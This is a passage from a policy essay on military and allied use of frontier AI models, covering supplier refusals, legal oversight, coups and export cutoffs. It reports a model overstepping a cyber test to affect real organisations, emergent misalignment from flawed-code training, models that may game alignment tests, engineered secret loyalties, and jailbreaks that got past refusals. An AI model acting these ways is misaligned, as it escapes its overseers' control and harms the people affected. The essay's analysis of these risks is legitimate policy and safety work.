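|---|---|---|
| Change in bets that a stock would rise | +12.2 percentage points | +7.4 percentage points |
| Words of uncertainty per 100, when criticizing its own decision | 3.7 before, 2.7 after | 3.5 before, 1.3 after |
| Change in stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |

The Google model made about 660 more optimistic bets than its unedited version on the same evidence. None of the four models had any skill at predicting the market, so the edit had changed their tendencies rather than their ability. An intelligence office would want to know about such a change, because a model that favors one reading of the evidence and expresses less doubt could mislead an analyst without refusing a question.

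These were small models, though, and abliteration is a crude method. A supplier that retrains a model carefully and measures the results might avoid most of the damage. Fafuła's paper is also a draft, and one of Fafuła's earlier findings disappeared once the two versions compared had the same technical setup. The stock-picking results may not show which way a military model would lean, if it leaned at all.

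Retraining has produced side effects too. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), whose work Fafuła cites, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. When the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a class, the effect almost vanished. A military model might likewise show fewer side effects if its training examples include who the user is and why the request is legitimate than if its training rewards compliance with every request.

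A commander needs a model that carries out its orders without exceeding them, and a low refusal rate is not evidence that a model will stay within its orders. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This does not show that switching off the safeguards caused the behavior.

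### How far a supplier can vouch for its model

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that severe hidden misalignment in its models was very unlikely. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker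 than outsiders would suppose.

The review was fairly light. It was based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. The company did not remove anything, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. METR had far more access for a second review, on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found the risk low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

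The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on them.

If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do much harm, each more capable version gives less assurance of safety, and Hegseth wants each new version in service within 30 days. There would be even less evidence that a special military version was safe, because fewer people would use it and the supplier might never see what went wrong on a classified network. This lack of evidence is a reason for caution about retraining models for compliance, but it also weakens the case of suppliers who ask the Pentagon to trust their judgment of what a model can safely do. The Pentagon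 and its suppliers would both benefit from tests run by someone independent of them.

### Who decides what is lawful

Under an "any lawful use" term, the government is normally the first to judge what the law allows. Commanders ask military lawyers, and larger questions go to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding and often keeps secret. In February 2025, Trump ordered that the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law control all executive branch employees. That month, Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force.

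Such opinions can be badly wrong. In August 2002, when the CIA wanted approval to waterboard prisoners, the Office of Legal Counsel defined torture very narrowly. It withdrew the opinion in 2004. A supplier bound to support every lawful use would have had trouble refusing to help with the interrogations during those two years.

Courts can correct the government, sometimes quickly. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction 17 days after the company sued on 9 March 2026, though it did not issue its judgment until late August. But Anthropic could sue because it knew what the government had done to it and could afford lawyers. American judges almost never review military targets, and at the average pace of the Iran campaign, US forces would have struck about 5,800 of them in 17 days.

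People under secret surveillance are in a worse position. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications, or certainly would. By then the National Security Agency had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk for years. From 2006 a secret court approved the collection, under a reading of a different statute that the public had never seen. In 2015, nine years after that approval began, a federal appeals court held that the statute did not authorize the program. The ruling depended on Edward Snowden's 2013 leak, which had revealed the program to the public.

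Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can examine a secret program without waiting for a lawsuit. But Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

Slow legal review is a bigger problem with frontier models than with rifles or databases, because an agency can do more with a model before anyone corrects it. The Pentagon could fairly point out that review has always been slow, and that nobody gives the makers of rifles or databases a veto for that reason. Law remains the best source of limits because the public can change it, but it is a poor safeguard against harm that is fast, secret and hard to reverse.

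### Data the government can buy

Government purchases of location data show how a practice can be legal without Congress having approved it. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. Agencies have argued that buying similar data from a broker is different, because nobody is compelled to hand it over. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for purchased data.

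The House passed a bill to close this gap in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress did pass a law that month to stop data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other adversaries. A broker may therefore be free to sell records to the Pentagon that it cannot sell to a company controlled by Beijing. The intelligence agencies adopted their own rules for purchased data in 2024, but a later administration can rewrite them.

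OpenAI said the Pentagon had no plans for mass domestic surveillance. Field's *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* cites an unnamed source who said the Pentagon had insisted on being able to analyze bulk data on Americans. Both accounts could be true if officials do not consider analyzing purchased records to be surveillance. Fortune (2026) reported that many AI researchers and policy experts criticized the deal, even though OpenAI said it had won the limits Anthropic wanted.

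### The people an unlawful order needs

Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow and failed, partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, that AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, analysts and officials, a leader needs fewer people and may be able to make the systems loyal to one person instead of to the law. Davidson and his coauthors also warn that someone could build secret loyalties into a model, and that a small group could gain exclusive access to models much more capable than any others.

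A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose that each person involved in an illegal operation has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people does so is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

Exposure is practically certain with 2,000 people but has an 18 percent chance with 20, which are roughly the sizes of the Iraq-era targeting cell and the Army team that matched it using Maven. The real effect is smaller, because people in a unit influence one another and many of the 2,000 would have seen too little of the operation to object. Software also keeps logs, which can help investigators if anyone outside the operation can read them.

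No frontier model can replace an army today, and a coup would still need people with weapons. The argument is more immediate for surveillance and for compiling lists of people, which are mostly desk work. It also applies more strongly to training a model to refuse nothing than to deleting a contract term, since Anthropic could not see whether anyone broke its terms.

### The supplier's own power

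Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" has some force here. If a model can refuse government requests, whoever trained it chose which ones it would refuse. A company could use that power to obstruct a lawful policy it disliked, favor one party, or bargain for a contract.

Soldiers disagree with one another, so one who wrongly refuses an order rarely stops an entire army. Copies of the same model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so if the supplier has taught the model to misread a type of lawful order, every copy could fail at once.

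Suppliers also have other kinds of influence. The Intercept reported that under its 2025 contracts, the Pentagon could brief the companies on operational missions and sought their feedback on its AI strategy. A company that had that knowledge and a model secretly loyal to it would be far more dangerous than one that publicly excludes two uses of its model. Anthropic rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as low in its risk report, but governments have no established way to confirm this.

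To guard against this danger, Davidson and his coauthors rely mainly on safeguards other than a supplier's veto. They want rules against helping with coups in government contracts and in the documents that govern models' behavior, and they want outside audits for secret loyalties. They also want militaries to buy from several suppliers, so that no one company's model, and no one person, controls too much. Michael wants several suppliers too, but on identical terms. If all of them also had to minimize refusals, the military would gain backups without gaining independent checks.

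### A contested order

Suppose large protests follow a disputed election, and the president orders the Pentagon to identify the organizers. Justice Department lawyers conclude in a secret opinion that the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops at home in some emergencies, permits this. Several military lawyers disagree. An officer gives a model purchased location records and asks it to name the owners of 50,000 phones that appeared at three or more protests.

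If the model is allowed to refuse, it does, and the officer can then assign people to the job. At ten minutes per phone, the work takes about 8,300 hours, or ten to eleven days for 100 analysts working eight hours a day. At the 1 percent rate above, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one analyst exposes the operation. The delay also gives military lawyers time to press their objections. But the officer might instead switch to a second supplier's model that accepts the task, and the refusal would then delay the list by only minutes.

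A model that is not allowed to refuse produces the names the same afternoon, with perhaps three people involved. The chance of exposure falls to 3 percent.

| | If the order was lawful | If the order was unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| The model may refuse | The Pentagon loses days, which could cost lives if some organizers plan an attack | Lawyers, analysts and perhaps a court have time to stop it |
| The model may not refuse | The Pentagon gets the names at once | Troops may act on the names before any judge hears of it |

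For this order, refusal seems the smaller risk. A late list can usually still be useful, but a court cannot undo an arrest or make officials forget a name. An order to shoot down incoming missiles is different, because a one-minute delay may be fatal and a later ruling can't help anyone.

Soldiers, however, are not free to refuse in a case like this, because American military law presumes that an order is lawful. A soldier who disobeys risks a court-martial unless the order is plainly illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A model that refused every contested order would be stricter than the soldiers it replaced. But one with "minimal refusal rates" might carry out even plainly illegal orders, which would make it laxer than they are.

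A model is also easy to deceive about the law because its only information about the situation comes from the user. The officer could claim that a judge had approved the search. The Chinese group that misused Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 got past its refusals with a similar lie.

A pause for human approval may therefore be better than leaving the decision to the model. The software could require a named lawyer to sign a written justification before it processed data on thousands of Americans, and could send a copy to an inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees. No company would have a veto, and a false claim of approval would leave evidence against whoever made it. But the Pentagon could remove a pause that existed only in its own software or policy, so Congress would have to require the pause by statute.

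## States that rely on another country's suppliers

Congress can bind the Pentagon and its suppliers because both are subject to American law, but most governments have no leading AI supplier under their jurisdiction. According to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI and produced all fifty of the top-ranked models. Other states can pay or bargain for access, but their laws cannot force Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

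A state that relies on a foreign supplier can lose access if the supplier refuses to serve it or if the supplier's own government orders the supplier to stop. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) treats these risks separately because they have different remedies. Exit rights in a contract can reduce the first risk but not the second, because an American company has to obey a US sanctions or export order whatever its contract promises.

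After the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, he reportedly lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. It corrected that testimony after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely.

### Starlink, Microsoft and Maven

The best-known case of an army relying on a foreign company's service during a war involves Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, rather than an AI model. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but the drones lost their Starlink connection. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, that Musk had ordered the coverage switched off. Musk replied that coverage had never been on there. He said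 he had refused Ukraine's emergency request to extend it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction.

Chavez attributes SpaceX's limits on Ukraine to the company alone, since no US order required them. But Musk has said that US sanctions on Crimea barred SpaceX from turning on the service there without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to do so. If he is right, Ukraine needed permission from both Musk and Washington. At the time, it could only ask Musk again and look for another way to attack. Its sea drones attacked Sevastopol on 29 October, so the refusal only delayed this kind of attack.

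Refusing to extend a service is different from withdrawing one that troops already use. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk ordered Starlink coverage cut over part of Ukraine's Kherson region in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and that troops lost contact with one another. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, which made Ukraine depend less on Musk's judgment and more on Washington's. Reuters reported in February 2025 that US negotiators seeking access to Ukraine's minerals had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink. Musk denied the report. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, so the company that runs Starlink now also supplies a frontier model.

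In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a review in response. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It relied on its own business records and did not look at the unit's data.

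Microsoft made this decision under pressure from its staff and the press, without an order from the US government. Israel could not reverse it, but the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli official said that the military had lost no operational capability. The case shows that a supplier can enforce a usage policy against a foreign intelligence agency, but that the agency can keep working if it has another supplier.

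Israel had already protected itself in another contract, Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud deal it signed with Google and Amazon in 2021. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported that the contract forbids the two companies from suspending Israel's access, even if they conclude that Israel has broken their terms of service. These terms amount to assured access and an override right, which Israel got by making two large companies compete for its business. A US sanctions order would still take precedence over the contract.

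On 25 March 2025, NATO's agency for communications and information systems finished buying a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for NATO's operational command. The purchase took six months from the statement of the requirement, which NATO called one of the fastest in its history. An American general always leads the command, so Washington has a strong interest in keeping the system running. A European member that wanted to use the system in an operation Washington opposed could not order Palantir to keep it running. It could object inside NATO or go back to its own national systems. The contract is not public, so it is unclear whether NATO has any right to notice before a cutoff or to a copy of the software.

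NATO has since added OpenAI as an AI supplier. Techzine reported in March 2026 that OpenAI was considering a deal for NATO's unclassified networks. Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that by November OpenAI had given NATO its most advanced cyber AI, and that NATO operators had used it to build and deploy agents in an exercise.

### Allied access to the strongest cyber models

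Before the US government intervened, suppliers decided which allies could use their cyber models, and access was uneven. In April OpenAI briefed the Five Eyes governments on GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). In May OpenAI offered European partners the next version. Anthropic's more powerful Mythos remained closed to most governments, Tech Brew noted.

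On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on Fable. It said that the flaws found with this method were minor and that other public models could find them too.

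Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. But Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, also criticized the process, calling the order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts".

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the order to Anthropic was the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model, rather than chip shipments or transfers of model weights. Customers who used the models through large cloud companies lost access at the same moment, because the order bound Anthropic and not the cloud companies. Government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy.

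Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). These were more than 100 companies and institutions, which The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) described as American. On 1 July the department was preparing to lift the controls on both Mythos and Fable, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Foreign users regained Fable that day, with tighter safeguards, after 19 days without it. Mythos took longer to reach European officials. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had access for testing by 10 September, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model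 for testing* (2026).

Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. An official explained, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The request had no legal force, but because of it Britain, one of America's closest intelligence partners, lost early access. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). In November AISI was again testing an unreleased OpenAI model.

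Allies may also get models late even when nobody has decided to withhold them. An executive order issued in June gives the US government a voluntary preview of the most capable models before any other trusted partner. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that the threshold for these models is classified, so allies cannot tell which ones the order covers. The order mentions a 30-day preview, and a wait that long would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the four-to-seven-month lead that closed models have in cyber work.

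### What a dependent state can do

Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to plan for losing a model as they do for losing other critical supplies. A state should buy from at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producing countries. It should hold the weights of an open-weight model as a fallback and regularly practice switching to it. Where possible, its contracts should provide for notice and a transition period. Governments should also negotiate terms of access with one another, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies, and remedies.

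These measures protect against different losses.

| Measure | If the supplier withdraws | If Washington orders a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Second American supplier | Work moves to the other model | Helps only if the order names one company or model |
| Notice period in the contract | Gives time to switch | No help, because the order overrides the contract |
| Closed model running on the state's own computers | The copy keeps working, without new versions | The copy may keep working, but support stops and further use may be illegal |
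| Open-weight model held at home | Unaffected | The copy keeps working |
| Agreement between governments | Little help unless it also binds the supplier | Helps as long as Washington honors it |

The advice to choose suppliers from different countries is hard for an American ally to follow. Only the United States and China produce leading models, and no NATO army is likely to send military data to a service in China. An ally would therefore choose two American suppliers. This would protect it if one company changed its policy, but the US government could still order both to stop supplying it.

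The open-weight fallback therefore matters most, and Grogan's argument for holding the weights applies more strongly to these states than to the United States. But a state also needs the hardware to run the model. The Chinese model Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, which would just fit on 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Its developer recommends at least 64 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for running such models would cost from tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Many states could afford that, whereas a single training run for a leading model may soon cost over a billion dollars.

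Allies could also lose Chinese open-weight models as a fallback. In July, the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on these models. If it pressed its allies to follow, both their main supply and their substitute could depend on US decisions. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend storing the weights domestically instead of relying on a website or hosting service that might close.

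Agreements between governments are the only measure aimed directly at the second dependence. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reported that in June the leaders discussed an access channel for "trusted partners". RUSI wrote that European leaders met Trump and the suppliers at the summit but did not discuss the June order or reach a firm result. Both accounts could be right, because leaders can discuss future access in private without challenging the order at that meeting.

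Chavez proposes that the United States promise to cut off a trusted partner only for stated reasons, normally after notice and a chance to fix the problem. He wants Congress to eventually turn these promises into law, since a president can revoke a policy quickly. His plan would help armies less than hospitals, because it would require continued service mainly for essential public services and lists "prohibited military or intelligence use" among the valid reasons for a cutoff. An ally fighting a war that the United States opposed might get little protection from it.

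The Trump administration set a partial precedent by promising the United Arab Emirates continued access to American chips. Officials called the promise "ironclad", and in return the Emirates accepted security conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Such a promise is not law, but breaking it publicly would make other countries trust Washington somewhat less. Doubts about access can be enough to make allies build their own systems. Europe paid for Galileo, its satellite navigation network, largely because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis.

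### Britain, France and Japan

Britain has concentrated on testing models, running them domestically and staying close to the American suppliers. Its public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold within a year of a January 2025 plan, and a £500 million fund supports British AI companies. RUSI reports that BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK are among the companies helping to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Calling it "frontier" is ambitious, because Isambard-AI, Britain's main public AI computer, draws about 5 megawatts, and a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence agreed a partnership with the American company Palantir that could be worth up to £750 million over five years.

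France has its own supplier, the Paris-based company Mistral. In December 2025 the armed forces ministry gave Mistral a framework agreement that lets all the armed services use its models on computers under French control. A 2023 law also allows the French government to requisition companies' goods and services when the country faces a serious threat, so France, unlike Britain, can compel a model supplier.

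After the June cutoff, President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. But Mistral has no model among the fifty top-ranked, and France's military AI computer uses American chips. In the same month as the Mistral agreement, France's domestic intelligence agency renewed its contract with Palantir for three years.

Japan's approach is less ambitious than France's. Woodward and Rogoyski call it selective fallback, meaning that Japan pays for some domestic models and computing power while continuing to buy from abroad. Its Defense Ministry chose seven priority fields for AI in 2024, including target detection, command and logistics. In 2025 its Digital Agency agreed to work with OpenAI on AI for civil servants. That December, Japanese newspapers reported a plan to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on a domestic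 model. Like Britain, Japan would lose its best models if Washington cut them off, but it is spending on domestic alternatives to limit the loss.

France has the surest access, though to weaker models, which is a reasonable choice for work that an older model can do. In cyber operations, Britain's closeness to the American suppliers may be worth more, even though events in September showed how quickly it can lose some of the benefit. A state with enough money would do well to combine the two approaches. Some European buyers already favor local companies, and RUSI notes that not being American has become a selling point in defense.

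### China and the duty to assist the state

China has leading suppliers under its own jurisdiction and broad laws for compelling them. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to assist with intelligence work, and the National Security Law of 2015 requires them to assist the security services and the military. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. A 2010 law on defense mobilization lets the state requisition civilian property in an emergency. The wording of these laws is broad enough to cover AI models, though none was written for them, and a Chinese company has no independent court in which to challenge an order.

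The best public evidence of use by China's military comes from purchasing records, patents and research papers. Reuters reviewed hundreds of these for an October 2025 investigation and found about a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models. Norinco, a state-owned arms company, had shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek for autonomous driving in combat support. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. These documents show what the military wants and what its suppliers advertise, but they are weaker evidence of what units actually use. No outside group has tested the Xi'an result.

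The Chinese military could download DeepSeek's R1 model without compelling the company or even asking it, because the license allows anyone to use the model for almost any purpose. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military and intelligence operations. If so, the company's cooperation is little evidence of what would happen if it refused.

In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built an intelligence tool on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no authorization, but it could not stop them. With open weights, a foreign army can keep using a model and ignore its usage policy without any legal power over the supplier.

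The Chinese government's power to compel companies to hand over their models would matter more if those companies stopped publishing their best ones. The government could then demand the weights and, judging by Chinese law, would probably get them. But there is no well-documented case of a Chinese model supplier refusing the military, so nobody outside China knows how well compulsion would work. Beijing could also order companies to stop publishing new models, which would hurt states that use them as a fallback in case Washington cuts off access to American models.

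The Chinese government has had less success when it needed something that Chinese companies could not produce. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company, instead of Nvidia. The training repeatedly failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, which delayed the model. Reuters found that Chinese military buyers were also still looking for Nvidia chips, despite US export controls. China's laws may assure its armed forces access to models that Chinese companies have already trained, but training new ones still depends partly on foreign hardware.
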